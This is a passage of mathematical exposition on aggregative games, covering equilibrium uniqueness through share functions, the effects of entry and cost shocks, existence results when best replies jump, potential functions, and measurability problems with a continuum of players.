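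As S begins to increase, the graph stays close to the segment, so the total and share at each of its points must both be too low to occur on the segment, or both too high. As S grows without bound, so does the total, while the share tends to zero because the player's actions are bounded. The graph is connected, since Bᵢ has convex values and a closed graph. To reach a high total and a low share, it must therefore pass through totals or shares that occur on the segment, which is impossible.

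So Bᵢ is a continuous function, and S + Bᵢ(S) takes every value from Bᵢ(0) upwards. By the aggregate crossing condition, each total X has only one backward reply, so Rᵢ and the share function sᵢ(X) = Rᵢ(X)/X are continuous functions. By the radial crossing condition, sᵢ takes no positive value twice, so it is either strictly increasing or strictly decreasing throughout the range where it is positive. It must be decreasing, because it is at most wᵢ/X, which tends to zero as X grows.

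In equilibrium the shares sum to one. The sum of the share functions falls strictly wherever it is positive, so it equals one at most once. If at least one player has a positive best reply to S = 0, then at a total equal to the largest such reply, one player's share is one and the sum is at least one. At very large totals the sum is close to zero. The game therefore has exactly one equilibrium with a positive total X, in which player i's action is X·sᵢ(X).

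In the three-firm market the share functions are (12 − cᵢ)/X − 1. They sum to 30/X − 3, which equals 1 at X = 7.5, and the shares at that total are 7/15, 5/15 and 3/15. Cornes and Hartley call the total at which a player's share reaches zero the player's "dropout value". Here the dropout values are 11, 10 and 9, the total outputs at which the price falls to each firm's unit cost.

Regular players need not have decreasing best replies. One of the games that Cornes and Hartley study has people searching for trading partners. Suppose that each of two people has the payoff x(2 + S) − x³/3, where x is their own effort and S is the other's. The best reply √(2 + S) rises with the other's effort. On a vertical line, total effort X is fixed, and the optimality condition x² + x = 2 + X has one positive solution. On a ray, S is a fixed multiple kx of x, and x² = 2 + kx also has one positive solution.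 Both people are therefore regular, and in the only equilibrium each makes an effort of 2.

### How far the conditions can be relaxed

We can hardly weaken these conditions if we impose them on each player separately. Suppose a player's share is σ at two different totals. If an opponent's share is 1 − σ at each of them, both are equilibrium totals. Cornes and Hartley show that the graph of one player's share may have flat or vertical stretches as long as all the other players are regular. If two players' graphs have such stretches, there may be several equilibria.

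One of their examples is a market in which the price is 2 − X up to a total of 1 and 3 − 2X beyond it, until it reaches zero. Two firms each have a unit cost of ⅓ and can produce up to 1. At a total of 1, producing more lowers the price twice as fast as producing less raises it. A firm producing between ⅓ and ⅔ therefore gains from neither change, and any split of the total that keeps both firms in this range is an equilibrium. All these equilibria have the same total, but each firm's graph contains a vertical segment at X = 1.

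Weaker conditions suffice when the players are identical. In a symmetric equilibrium, each of the n players has the share 1/n, so Cornes and Hartley need the crossing conditions only at shares up to 1/n and the corresponding totals. For identical firms with constant unit costs and a constant elasticity of demand, this extends uniqueness from elasticities above 1 to those above 1/n.

### Checking the marginal payoff

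If payoffs are smooth, we can check the crossing conditions by differentiating Dᵢ. The aggregate condition holds if ∂Dᵢ/∂x < 0 wherever Dᵢ = 0, because Dᵢ can then cross zero only from above as x rises with X fixed, and so at most once. For the radial condition, we differentiate Dᵢ with respect to X along the ray x = σX, which gives σ∂Dᵢ/∂x + ∂Dᵢ/∂X. Multiplying by X > 0 gives the corresponding test, x∂Dᵢ/∂x + X∂Dᵢ/∂X < 0 wherever Dᵢ = 0.

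These tests do not involve the payoff at the profile in which everyone chooses zero, so they also work when payoffs jump there. Suppose that actions can be any numbers from 0 upwards, that payoffs are smooth away from the zero profile, and that each player satisfies four conditions at every positive total X:

- If Dᵢ(x, X) = 0 for some x from 0 to X, then ∂Dᵢ/∂x < 0 there.
- If Dᵢ(x, X) = 0 for some x above 0 and up to X, then x∂Dᵢ/∂x + X∂Dᵢ/∂X < 0 there.
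- If Dᵢ(0, X) ≤ 0, then Dᵢ(0, X′) ≤ 0 at every larger total X′.
- Dᵢ(x, X) < 0 whenever x exceeds some bound that does not depend on X.

The third condition ensures that a player who drops out stays out at higher totals, and the fourth replaces a cap on actions. Under these conditions the game has at most one equilibrium. It has exactly one if some player would gain by raising a small positive action when no rival is active, that is, if Dᵢ(x, x) > 0 for all small x > 0. If no player would, the share of each player who would be active at some total has a limit as X tends to zero, and an equilibrium with a positive total exists exactly when these limits sum to more than one.

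### A contest for a prize of 120

Three contestants compete for a prize worth 120. Contestant i exerts effort xᵢ and wins with probability xᵢ/X, where X is total effort. Each unit of effort costs cᵢ, which is 1 for contestant 1 and 1.5 for contestants 2 and 3, so the expected payoff is 120xᵢ/X − cᵢxᵢ. Firms choosing outputs xᵢ have the same payoffs in a market where buyers always spend 120 in total, since the price is then 120/X.

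The marginal payoff is

Dᵢ(x, X) = 120(X − x)/X² − cᵢ.

The derivative of Dᵢ with respect to x is −120/X², which is negative. Where Dᵢ = 0, the expression in the second test equals −120(X − x)/X², which is −cᵢ. Dᵢ(0, X) = 120/X − cᵢ falls with X, and Dᵢ is negative whenever x is above 120/cᵢ. All four conditions therefore hold.

Setting Dᵢ to zero and dividing by X gives the share function

sᵢ(X) = 1 − cᵢX/120,

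or 0 where this is negative. The three shares sum to 3 − 4X/120, which is one at X = 60. The shares are ½, ¼ and ¼, so the efforts are 30, 15 and 15. To check contestant 1, whose rivals spend 30 in total, note that D₁(30, 60) = 120·30/3600 − 1 = 0. Since cᵢX = 120(1 − sᵢ), a contestant's payoff is 120sᵢ², which gives 30, 7.5 and 7.5.

Kakutani's theorem does not directly prove existence here because, as we saw earlier, a contestant whose rivals spend nothing has no best reply, so the joint best reply is empty at some profiles. The best reply to a small positive S is √(120S/cᵢ) − S, which tends to 0 with S, so setting Bᵢ(0) = {0} would fill the gap and satisfy Kakutani's conditions. However, it would also make the profile of zeros a fixed point. That profile is not an equilibrium, since any contestant could win the whole prize by spending a tiny amount, and the theorem does not guarantee that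 another fixed point exists.

A better fix, which Acemoglu and Jensen use, is to add a small positive number r to the denominator, so that contestant i wins with probability xᵢ/(X + r). Payoffs are then continuous, and the existence proof applies. In our contest, total effort is about 59.5 with r = 1 and about 59.95 with r = 0.1, and it tends to 60 as r shrinks to zero. The limit is an equilibrium of the original contest because total effort stays away from zero, where the original payoffs are discontinuous.

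Existence follows from the share functions. Every share tends to 1 as X tends to zero, so with three contestants the sum starts near 3 and must pass through 1 as X increases. With a single contestant, the sum never exceeds 1 and there is no equilibrium.

Suppose that a fourth person, with a unit cost of 2.5, could join. This person's share reaches zero at a total of 120/2.5 = 48. At the current total of 60, the first unit of effort would cost 2.5 and raise the chance of winning by 1/60, which is worth only 2. The fourth person therefore stays out, and the equilibrium does not change.

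### Entry

A newcomer with a unit cost of 1.5 joins. The four shares then sum to 4 − 5.5X/120, which equals one at X = 360/5.5, or about 65.5, and this is below the newcomer's dropout value of 80.

| Contestant | Effort before entry | Payoff before entry | Effort after entry | Payoff after entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost 1 | 30 | 30 | 29.8 | 24.8 |
| Cost 1.5, each of two | 15 | 7.5 | 11.9 | 4.0 |
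| Entrant, cost 1.5 | – | – | 11.9 | 4.0 |

Cornes and Hartley prove that entry raises the total whenever all players are regular and the entrant's share is positive at the old total. The incumbents' shares sum to one at that total, so adding the entrant's share brings the sum above one. Since shares fall as the total rises, the new total must be higher. Players who were inactive stay inactive, because their shares were already zero at the old total.

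Every incumbent's share sᵢ is lower or still zero, and X is higher, so the total X(1 − sᵢ) of the incumbent's rivals has risen. Each active incumbent is therefore worse off if payoffs fall as the rivals' total rises, as in contests and oligopolies, and better off if payoffs rise with it, as with a public good.

Whether an incumbent does more or less after another player enters depends on the slope of its best reply. In the three-firm market, where best replies fall, an entrant with a unit cost of 2 raises total output from 7.5 to 8, and the incumbents cut their outputs from 3.5, 2.5 and 1.5 to 3, 2 and 1. In the search game, where best replies rise, adding a third person raises each person's effort from 2 to 1 + √3, or about 2.73, and each person's payoff from about 5.3 to 13.6.

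In a contest, the direction can differ between players. The backward reply X − cᵢX²/120 rises with X while the contestant's share is above one half, then falls. Contestant 1 in the example starts at exactly one half, so their effort hardly changes. If contestant 1's cost were 0.75, the total before entry would be 64 and they would spend 38.4, a share of 60 percent. After the same entry, they would spend about 39.2, while the other two incumbents would each cut their effort from 12.8 to 9.8.

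As more identical players enter, the total approaches their common dropout value. With n contestants whose unit cost is 1.5, total effort is 80(n − 1)/n, which tends to 80 as n grows. Their combined costs tend to 120, the value of the prize.

### Shocks to costs and payoffs

Under strong concavity, Corchón derives the effects of a shock from the marginal payoffs. Suppose a change, such as a fall in a firm's unit cost, raises player i's marginal payoff at every x and X. If the total fell, the other active players would have to do more to keep their marginal payoffs at zero, and so would player i, so the total could not have fallen. The total therefore rises, the others do less, and player i does more. If firm 3's unit cost in the three-firm market falls from 3 to 1, total output rises from 7.5 to 8. Firm 3's output rises from 1.5 to 3, and the other two firms cut theirs to 3 and 2.

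A shock that raises everyone's marginal payoff also raises the total, but it need not raise every player's action. If the three firms' unit costs fall from 1, 2 and 3 to 0.5, 0.5 and 1, total output rises to 8.5. Firm 1's output still falls from 3.5 to 3, because its rivals' costs fall by more than its own.

Corchón's results assume conditions that imply a single equilibrium. *Aggregate Comparative Statics* drops this requirement and follows the smallest and the largest equilibrium total instead. One group of results needs only continuity, compact action sets and best replies that fall as the others do more, so it also covers payoffs that are not quasi-concave. Acemoglu and Jensen prove that

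- entry lowers the smallest and the largest equilibrium total of the existing players;
- a shock that raises one player's marginal payoff raises that player's smallest and largest equilibrium action, and lowers the totals of the others that go with them;
- a shock that acts on payoffs like an addition to the total lowers the smallest and the largest equilibrium total.

Here "lowers" and "raises" include the case of no change. Government spending on a public good is a shock of the last kind. Suppose two people each have an income of 9 and the payoff (9 − x)(X + g), where x is the person's own contribution, X is the total of both contributions and g is the government's. The backward reply is 9 − X − g, so the total solves 18 − 2X − 2g = X. Without government spending, each person gives 3. If the government spends 3, each gives 2, and the total supply of the public good rises from 6 to 7. It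 would have risen to 9 if both people had kept giving 3.

The other group of results does not require best replies to fall, but assumes that payoffs are smooth and have a single peak or plateau in the player's own action, and that ∂Dᵢ/∂x < 0 wherever Dᵢ = 0. Each backward reply is then a continuous function, but shares may rise, so there may be several equilibria. The graph of the summed backward replies starts on or above the diagonal and ends below it. Entry, or a shock that raises marginal payoffs, shifts this graph up. Its first and last crossings with the diagonal therefore move right or stay put, so neither the smallest nor the largest equilibrium total can fall. For contests in which an effort x counts as h(x) and costs c(x), it is enough that h″/h′ never exceeds c″/c′, so that costs curve upwards at least as much as the effect of effort.

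### What can go wrong without strong concavity

Corchón gives examples in which entry has the opposite effect to the one his propositions predict. In one, taken from Seade, only the prediction about the incumbent's own output fails. The price is X^(−0.8) and each unit costs 1. A single firm produces about 0.13, but with two firms each produces about 0.26, so the incumbent nearly doubles its output when a rival enters. The firms are still regular, with the share function (1 − X^0.8)/0.8, so the equilibrium is unique and total output rises, as Cornes and Hartley's theorem implies.

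Another of Corchón's examples has linear demand and concave costs. For instance, let the price be 12 − X and let an output x of at most 6 cost 9x − ¾x². The marginal payoff is 3 − X + x/2, which rises with x at a fixed total, so strong concavity fails. Profit is still concave in x when the total changes with x, and the best reply is 6 − 2S, or 0 where this is negative. A single firm produces 6. With two firms there is an equilibrium in which each produces 2, so entry cuts total output from 6 to 4 and raises the price from 6 to 8.

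The slope of −2 makes the backward replies many-valued, and the duopoly has two more equilibria, (6, 0) and (0, 6). The incumbent's output was 6 before entry and can be 0, 2 or 6 after it. Neither the smallest nor the largest of these is above 6, in line with Acemoglu and Jensen's result, but total output in the symmetric equilibrium has fallen from 6 to 4.

The symmetric equilibrium also responds perversely to a cost shock. If firm 1's unit cost falls by 0.3, its marginal payoff becomes 3.3 − X + x/2. The equilibrium in which both firms produce then moves from (2, 2) to (1.8, 2.4), so firm 1 produces less even though its cost fell. The other two equilibria do not change, so firm 1's smallest and largest equilibrium outputs are still 0 and 6.

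## Finite games whose best replies jump

Five firms sell at the price 12 − X, where X is their total output. As in the earlier example with a fixed cost, each firm pays x²/2 to produce x and 6 to open, so it stays shut if its rivals together produce more than 6. For X from 6 to 8, its backward reply contains both 0 and (12 − X)/2.

If every firm always chooses the larger output, the five outputs sum to 5(12 − X)/2 for X up to 8 and to 0 beyond. The sum drops from 10 to 0 at X = 8, so it never equals X. Kakutani's theorem requires filling this gap, which would produce a fixed point where every firm makes 1.6. But 1.6 is not a best reply, since a firm facing a rival output of 6.4 does best to stay shut.

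The market still has equilibria, because the firms need not all make the same choice. In one equilibrium, four firms produce 2 each and the fifth stays shut, so X = 8. There are also equilibria in which three firms produce 2.4 each or two produce 3 each, with the other firms shut. With a continuum of firms, a suitable fraction could always open, but with finitely many we need to show that some whole number of open firms gives an equilibrium.

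The backward reply depends on the direction of the jump. Suppose a best reply is constant except for a jump at S = 6. If it drops from 2 to 0, the backward reply contains 2 for totals up to 8 and 0 for totals from 6 upwards, so it contains both for totals from 6 to 8. If it rises from 0 to 2, the backward reply contains 0 for totals up to 6 and 2 for totals from 8 upwards. It is empty for totals strictly between 6 and 8, so no equilibrium can have such a total.

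### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each choose 0 or 1. Player 1 wins if the choices match and player 2 wins if they differ. Player 1's best reply increases with player 2's action, while player 2's best reply decreases with player 1's action.

| Total X | R₁(X) | R₂(X) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | {0} | empty |
| 1 | empty | {0, 1} |
| 2 | {1} | empty |

At every total one player has no backward reply, so the game has no equilibrium unless the players randomise.

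The same thing can happen in a market where both firms have constant unit costs and no fixed costs. Novshek (1984) gives an example in *On the Existence of Cournot Equilibrium*. The price is 2 − X for total output X up to 0.99, falls only from 1.01 to 1 as X rises to about 5.26, and then drops quickly to zero. Firm 1's unit cost is about 1.10 and firm 2's is 0.9525.

Firm 2 can sell about half a unit at a high price or flood the market at a margin of 0.0475. Each unit that firm 1 produces lowers firm 2's profit by about 0.5 if firm 2 sells at the high price, but by only 0.0475 if it floods the market. So when firm 1's output rises above 0.0525, firm 2 switches to flooding and its output jumps from about 0.5 to about 5.2. But firm 1 wants to produce about 0.2 if firm 2 sells half a unit, and nothing if firm 2 floods the market. Whatever firm 1 produces, firm 2's best reply makes firm 1 want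 to produce a different amount, as in matching pennies.

### An entry game with three players

Three players each choose 1 (enter a market) or 0 (stay out). If N players enter, each entrant earns 2.5 − N and the others earn 0. A player who faces S other entrants would earn 1.5 − S by entering, so the best reply is 1 if S is 0 or 1, and 0 if S is 2.

A total of 0 cannot be an equilibrium, since every player would want to enter. At a total of 1, the entrant faces no others and is content, but each player who stays out faces one entrant and would rather enter. At a total of 2, each entrant faces one other and the player who stays out faces two, so no player wants to switch. At a total of 3, each player faces two other entrants and would rather have stayed out.

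| Total X | Rᵢ(X) for each player | Possible sums of three replies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | empty | none |
| 1 | {1} | 3 |
| 2 | {0, 1} | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| 3 | empty | none |

Only the total 2 appears among the sums in its own row, so exactly two players enter in equilibrium. There are three such equilibria, one for each player who could stay out. The entrants earn 0.5 each, and the outsider would lose 0.5 by joining them.

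The game has no symmetric equilibrium. If all three players follow the same rule for choosing from {0, 1} at X = 2, their choices sum to 0 or 3, not 2. An equilibrium exists here and in the five-firm market because the equilibrium condition lets players choose different elements of the same set.

### Output competition with arbitrary costs

Novshek proved that such an equilibrium always exists in output competition if the price P satisfies one condition:

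P′(Z) + ZP″(Z) ≤ 0 at every total Z where the price is positive.

The price must also fall smoothly until it reaches zero. Costs must not fall as output rises, and they may jump up only just after a given output, as they do just above zero when opening has a fixed cost. Otherwise, costs can take any form and differ between firms. Earlier theorems required convex costs, together with either identical firms or a concave demand curve.

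The condition implies that a firm's marginal revenue falls when its rivals produce more. Suppose a firm considers raising its output from y to y′. The extra cost does not depend on the rivals, but the extra revenue is smaller when they produce more. If the firm does not prefer y′ to y at one rival output, it cannot prefer y′ at a higher one. Its best reply therefore never rises as its rivals produce more, and all its jumps are downwards. Linear demand satisfies the condition, so the theorem covers the five-firm market. Constant-elasticity demand never satisfies it.

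Novshek finds the equilibrium by starting at a total so high that nobody produces and then lowering it, while each firm's output follows its backward reply. When a higher output becomes available to some firms, he moves them to it one at a time, as long as the sum of the outputs does not exceed the total. In the five-firm market, no firm produces until the total falls to 8, where an output of 2 becomes available. Moving four firms to that output brings the sum to 8, which equals the total. In the entry game, entering becomes attractive at a total of 2, and the equilibrium is reached when the second player enters. The procedure is harder to follow if a backward reply rises with the total over some range, because the search may then have to reverse direction.

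Novshek also shows that the condition is close to necessary. If it fails at some output that earns more revenue than every smaller output, given what the rivals produce, then there is a set of firms with admissible costs for which the market has no equilibrium. An equilibrium still exists despite upward jumps if the firms are identical and have convex costs, a result Novshek credits to McManus. The firms' common best reply can then jump only upwards, so it cannot jump down over the line on which all firms produce the same amount.

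Kukushkin (2005), in *"Strategic supplements" in games with polylinear interactions*, doubts that Novshek's text contains a proof in the strict sense, though he praises "the mysterious beauty of the construction". He had published a rigorous version in 1994 that is not limited to output competition. He assumes that each player's actions form a compact set of numbers, such as an interval or a finite list, and that the other players' actions matter only through their sum S. He also assumes that each player's best-reply correspondence has a closed graph and a decreasing selection, which is a function that picks one best reply to each S and never rises with S. Under these conditions an equilibrium exists, even if the sets of best replies are not convex.

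### Why Tarski's theorem stops at two players

For two players with decreasing best replies r₁ and r₂, Tarski's theorem is enough to prove that an equilibrium exists. The function r₁(r₂(x₁)) composes two decreasing functions, so it is increasing and has a fixed point x₁*. Then x₁* and r₂(x₁*) form an equilibrium. We could also reverse the order of player 2's actions and apply the theorem to both best replies together, since each would then increase with the other player's action.

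With three players, reversing the order on player 2's strategies makes the relations between players 1 and 2 and between players 2 and 3 increasing, but the relation between players 1 and 3 remains decreasing. No choice of orders makes all three increasing. Applying the joint best reply twice does not solve the problem, because a fixed point of the double reply need not be an equilibrium. In the entry game, the best replies to (0, 0, 0) are (1, 1, 1), and the best replies to (1, 1, 1) are (0, 0, 0), so both profiles are fixed points of the double reply, but neither is an equilibrium.

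Decreasing replies alone do not guarantee an equilibrium for three players. Kukushkin (2015), in *Cournot tâtonnement in aggregative games with monotone best responses*, gives an example that amounts to a ring. Player 1 wants to be active exactly when player 2 is inactive, player 2 when player 3 is inactive, and player 3 when player 1 is inactive. If player 1 is active, then player 3 is inactive, so player 2 is active, and player 1 should be inactive. Assuming player 1 is inactive also leads to a contradiction. Players who respond to the sum of the others' actions cannot form such a ring, because each reacts to every other player in the same way.

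### A proof for whole-number actions

Suppose each player i chooses a whole number from 0 to wᵢ and rᵢ(S) is a decreasing selection from player i's best replies. We construct a function of the whole profile whose maximizer is an equilibrium.

1. For each player i and each unit k from 1 to wᵢ, let θᵢ(k) be the number of possible totals S at which rᵢ(S) is at least k. Since rᵢ never rises, these are the totals 0, 1, …, θᵢ(k) − 1. Thus rᵢ(S) is at least k exactly when S < θᵢ(k).
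2. Give the k-th unit of player i's action the value vᵢ(k) = θᵢ(k) − ½, and define

   P(x) = Σᵢ [vᵢ(1) + … + vᵢ(xᵢ)] − Σ xᵢxⱼ,

   where the last sum runs over all pairs of different players, each pair counted once.
3. Hold the other players' total at S. The products that contain xᵢ add up to xᵢS, so raising player i's action from k − 1 to k changes P by θᵢ(k) − ½ − S. This change is positive if k is at most rᵢ(S), and negative if k is larger. So P rises until player i's action reaches rᵢ(S) and falls after that.
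4. There are finitely many profiles, so P has a maximum. At the maximum no player can raise P by changing their own action, so every player is choosing rᵢ(S). This is a best reply, so the profile is an equilibrium.

In the entry game, a player enters at S = 0 and S = 1, so θ = 2 and the only unit is worth 1.5. With N entrants there are N(N − 1)/2 pairs of entrants, and each pair contributes a product of 1. So P = 1.5N − N(N − 1)/2, which is 0, 1.5, 2 and 1.5 for N = 0, 1, 2 and 3. The maximum is at N = 2, which is the equilibrium number of entrants.

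The proof works because the sum of the products xᵢxⱼ includes each player's action multiplied by the total of the others' actions. One function, P, can therefore represent every player's response to S at once. Kukushkin (2005) uses the same function with integrals in place of the sums, which also covers actions on an interval. In the five-firm market, P equals 25.2 at the equilibria with three open firms and 24 at those with two or four, so maximising P finds an equilibrium but can miss others.

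### Ties, pseudo-potentials and best-reply potentials

In *Strategic complements and substitutes, and potential games* (2006), Dubey, Haimanko and Zapechelnyuk developed this method from a device that Huang had used for another purpose in a 2002 thesis. They call a function like P a pseudo-potential. Maximising a pseudo-potential over one player's action, with the other players' actions held fixed, always gives a best reply, but it may miss some of that player's other best replies. Dubey and colleagues showed that games with aggregation have a pseudo-potential if best replies rise with the others' actions or if they fall. One consequence is that Cournot competition has an equilibrium when firms can produce only in whole units.

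Jensen, in *Aggregative games and best-reply potentials* (2010), gives conditions for a best-reply potential, which is stronger than a pseudo-potential. A best-reply potential is a function whose maximisers over one player's action are exactly that player's best replies. The sum game has one if every selection from the best replies is decreasing, whereas one decreasing selection per player is enough for a pseudo-potential.

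Changing the payoff of entry from 2.5 − N to 2 − N makes a player who faces one entrant indifferent. There are now equilibria with one entrant, where the outsiders are indifferent, and equilibria with two, where the entrants are indifferent. If we select "enter" at the tie, the unit is again worth 1.5, and P is highest only at N = 2, which misses the equilibria with one entrant. If we instead value the unit at 1, the total at which the player is indifferent, P = N − N(N − 1)/2. This equals 0, 1, 1 and 0 for N = 0, 1, 2 and 3, so it is highest at all the equilibria.

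The same adjustment works whenever all selections are decreasing, provided we also delete every action that is never a best reply. In the five-firm market, a firm that faces a rival output of 6 is indifferent between 0 and 2, and the adjusted P is flat from 0 to 2. An output of 1 therefore maximises P without being a best reply. It is not a best reply to any other rival output either, so we can delete it.

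When only some selections are decreasing, there may be no best-reply potential at all. Kukushkin (2013), in *Approximate Nash equilibrium under the single crossing conditions*, gives a game with the following best replies:

- Player 1 chooses 4 against a total of 0, any of 1, 2 and 3 against totals from 1 to 5, and 0 against 6.
- Player 2 chooses 5 against totals up to 2 and 0 against higher ones.
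- Player 3 chooses 1 against totals up to 4 and 0 against higher ones.

If player 1 always picks 2 in the middle range, the selection is decreasing, and (2, 5, 0) is one of the resulting equilibria. But player 1 may also pick 1 against a total of 1 and 3 against a total of 5. The players can then leave (3, 0, 0) and return to it in eight changes, each replacing an action that is not a best reply with one that is. A best-reply potential would have to rise at each change, so none can exist.

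### Aggregates other than the sum

The construction needs only a function in which each player's action is multiplied by what that player responds to. Player i can therefore respond to a weighted total σᵢ, the sum of aᵢⱼxⱼ over the other players j, instead of the ordinary sum, as long as aᵢⱼ = aⱼᵢ. The products in P then have the weights aᵢⱼ as coefficients. Kukushkin's 2005 theorem requires each best reply to rise with σᵢ but allows negative weights. The ordinary sum with falling replies is the case in which every weight is −1.

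One of Kukushkin's examples concerns the owners of neighbouring car parks, who decide how much lighting to install. Light spills into neighbouring car parks, and brighter lighting makes an owner's insurance cheaper, but each increase in brightness saves less than the last. Each owner installs less when the neighbours install more. The spillover depends mainly on distance, which is the same in both directions, so the weights are symmetric and the game has an equilibrium even if the cost of lighting is not convex. Owners in the middle receive more light than those at the edge, so the owners do not respond to a common total.

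Matching pennies fails this symmetry condition. Player 1's reply rises with x₂, so a₁₂ must be positive, while player 2's reply falls with x₁, so a₂₁ must be negative. The three-player ring fails it too, because player 1 responds to player 2 but player 2 does not respond to player 1.

With symmetric weights, some replies can slope up and others down. Two firms may each raise their advertising when the other does and cut it when a third firm raises its own, provided that the third also cuts its advertising when they raise theirs. Kukushkin's theorem also allows products of several players' actions in σᵢ. Jensen's theorem covers the quasi-aggregative games defined earlier, including those whose payoffs depend on a player's own action and a linear combination of the mean and the variance of all the actions.

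According to Kukushkin (2015), the largest or smallest of the others' actions can also replace the sum, although P cannot be built in the same way. A list of several totals cannot replace the sum in general. The ring of three is a game with several totals if we write each player's action as a vector, with a separate coordinate for each player, because each player then responds to one coordinate of a sum of vectors.

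### Best replies without a closed graph

The integer proof needs no continuity, because a function on a finite set always has a maximum. On an interval, the theorems of 1994 and 2010 assume that best replies have a closed graph. Kukushkin (2015) removes this assumption for the sum and for Jensen's aggregates if the action sets are compact and every best reply is monotone. An equilibrium then exists even if each player must use one particular monotone selection. In the entry game with payoff 2 − N, two players enter if indifferent players must enter, and one enters if they must stay out.

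The regulator's rule from the discussion of Berge's theorem gives a best-reply graph that is missing a limit point. A firm produces 2 if its rivals' total is at most 1, and 1 if the total is higher. Two such firms have an equilibrium in which one produces 2 and the other 1, and three have an equilibrium in which each produces 1.

The function P is not enough in this case. Suppose that two players choose numbers from 0 to 2, and that each one's best reply to the other's action x is x/2 + 1 if x is at least 1, and x/2 + ½ otherwise. If both start below 1 and take turns to reply, they approach (1, 1). This is not an equilibrium, because the best reply to 1 is 1.5. The only equilibrium is (2, 2). P is ½ at (1, 1) and still ½ after player 1 moves to 1.5, so Kukushkin adds a rule that ranks profiles with equal values of P.

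If the payoffs themselves jump, best replies may not exist. Kukushkin (2013) shows that an ε-equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than ε by deviating, still exists for every positive ε. The result assumes that the weights are symmetric, that each player's payoff is bounded above in their own action, and that the gain from a higher action never falls as σᵢ rises.

### A test for an exact potential

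An exact potential is a function that changes by exactly as much as the payoff of any player who changes their action. Its maxima are equilibria whatever the shape of the best replies. Luckraz (2026), in *Existence of Pure Strategy Nash Equilibria in Finite Noncooperative Games*, gives a test that compares the payoffs at four profiles at a time and needs no derivatives. Take two players i and j, a move by i from x to x′ and a move by j from y to y′, and hold everyone else fixed at a total of Z. For an aggregative game, write i's gain from the move when the others' total is S as

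gᵢ(S) = uᵢ(x′, S + x′) − uᵢ(x, S + x),

and define gⱼ in the same way. An exact potential exists if and only if, for all such choices,

gᵢ(Z + y′) − gᵢ(Z + y) = gⱼ(Z + x′) − gⱼ(Z + x).

In words, j's move must change i's gain by as much as i's move changes j's gain. If this holds, the sum of the movers' gains along any sequence of moves from a given starting profile depends only on the final profile. In the entry game, the gain from entering is 1.5 − S, and each player's entry lowers it by 1 for every other player, so the condition holds. The first entrant gains 1.5, the second gains 0.5 and the third gains −0.5. The running sums are 0, 1.5, 2 and 1.5, which match the values of P.

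If we double player 3's payoffs, the test fails because player 1's entry now lowers player 3's gain by 2, while player 3's entry lowers player 1's gain by 1. Yet no best reply has changed, so P is still a best-reply potential. An exact potential is therefore sufficient for an equilibrium but not necessary.

The total in gᵢ must change with the player's own action. Luckraz's version for aggregative games holds it fixed, which repeats the confusion between Bᵢ and Tᵢ. Under that version, a two-player game with payoffs X² and 0 would qualify, even though player 2's action changes player 1's gain and player 1's action never changes player 2's gain. Another theorem in the paper cannot be right, because it guarantees an equilibrium under a condition that every finite game satisfies, and matching pennies has no pure-strategy equilibrium.

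### A checklist

When best replies may jump, we can look for an equilibrium by checking three things in order.

1. **The sign of the slope.** Take two actions x < x′ and see how the gain uᵢ(x′, S + x′) − uᵢ(x, S + x) changes with S. If it falls strictly, every selection from the best replies is decreasing. Otherwise some x would be a best reply to S and a larger x′ a best reply to a larger total, so the gain would be at most zero at the first total and at least zero at the second. If the gain never rises but is sometimes constant, the largest best reply is still a decreasing selection. If the gain rises with S, the same statements hold with "increasing" in place of "decreasing".
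2. **The same sign for all players.** If all replies rise, Tarski's theorem gives an equilibrium whether or not the game is aggregative. If all replies fall, it does so for two players, and for more players we go on to the third check. If the signs differ, each pair of players must at least respond to each other in the same direction. Ewerhart (2017) shows that in a smooth game this must hold at every equilibrium in the interior of the action sets if some function rises whenever a player gains by deviating. Without it there may still be an equilibrium, as in the contests of the previous section, but we have to prove it by convexity or by adding up shares.
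3. **The type of aggregator.** A sum works, as does a weighted sum with symmetric weights, the largest or smallest of the others' actions, and any aggregate that meets Jensen's conditions. If players respond to several totals, or if one player affects another without being affected in return, decreasing replies do not guarantee an equilibrium.

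## A continuum of players: choosing best replies measurably

In a finite game, we can pick any best reply for each player and add them up. With a continuum of players, the sum becomes an integral, and an arbitrary choice of best replies may not be integrable. Before we look for a fixed point, we need to know that at every aggregate there is at least one integrable profile of best replies.

### Players, payoffs and profiles

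A player space (Ω, λ) is a set Ω of players with a measure λ, which gives each measurable group's share of the population. Some groups may not be measurable, but the whole population is, and so are the complement of every measurable group and the union of every sequence of measurable groups. The population has measure 1, and λ is countably additive, which means that the measures of a sequence of disjoint measurable groups add up to the measure of their union. In a nonatomic game, we can split every group of positive measure into two groups of equal measure, so a single player has measure zero. For example, the players can be the points of the interval [0, 1], with length as the measure.

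Player t has a set Aₜ of feasible actions and a payoff uₜ(x, m), where x is the player's own action and m is the aggregate. Tₜ(m) is again the player's set of best replies to a fixed m.

The aggregate of a profile x is the integral ∫x(t)dλ. Computing it requires, for every number c, the measure of the group of players whose actions exceed c. If all these groups are measurable, x is a measurable function. When the only actions are 0 and 1, the aggregate is the measure of the group that chooses 1. If that group is not measurable, the aggregate m that enters the payoffs is undefined.

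A profile is therefore a measurable function with a finite integral, so not every list of feasible actions is a profile. Jacquot and Wan (2019), in *Nonatomic Aggregative Games with Infinitely Many Types*, point out that this requirement links the players' choices in a way that has no counterpart in finite games. A deviation by one player causes no difficulty, because a measurable function stays measurable when we change it at a single point. But Khan and Papageorgiou (1985) observe in *On Cournot-Nash Equilibria in Generalized Qualitative Games with a Continuum of Players* that we cannot define an average response without some structure on the set of players.

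### Two games with a nonmeasurable group

To construct a group of players without a length, join the ends of the interval [0, 1] to make a circle. Put two players in the same class if the distance between them along the circle is rational, and let V contain exactly one player from each class. Now shift V around the circle by every rational number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. The shifted copies form a sequence of sets that cover the circle without overlapping. If V had a length, every copy would have the same length, and these lengths would add up to 1, the length of the circle. But they would add up to zero if V had length zero and to infinity if its length were positive, so V has no length.

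Suppose that every player chooses 0 or 1 and always receives a payoff of 0, so both actions are always best replies. If the players in V choose 1 and the others choose 0, everyone is playing a best reply, but the profile has no aggregate. The problem is only our selection from the best replies, since the game still has equilibria, such as the profile in which everyone chooses 0.

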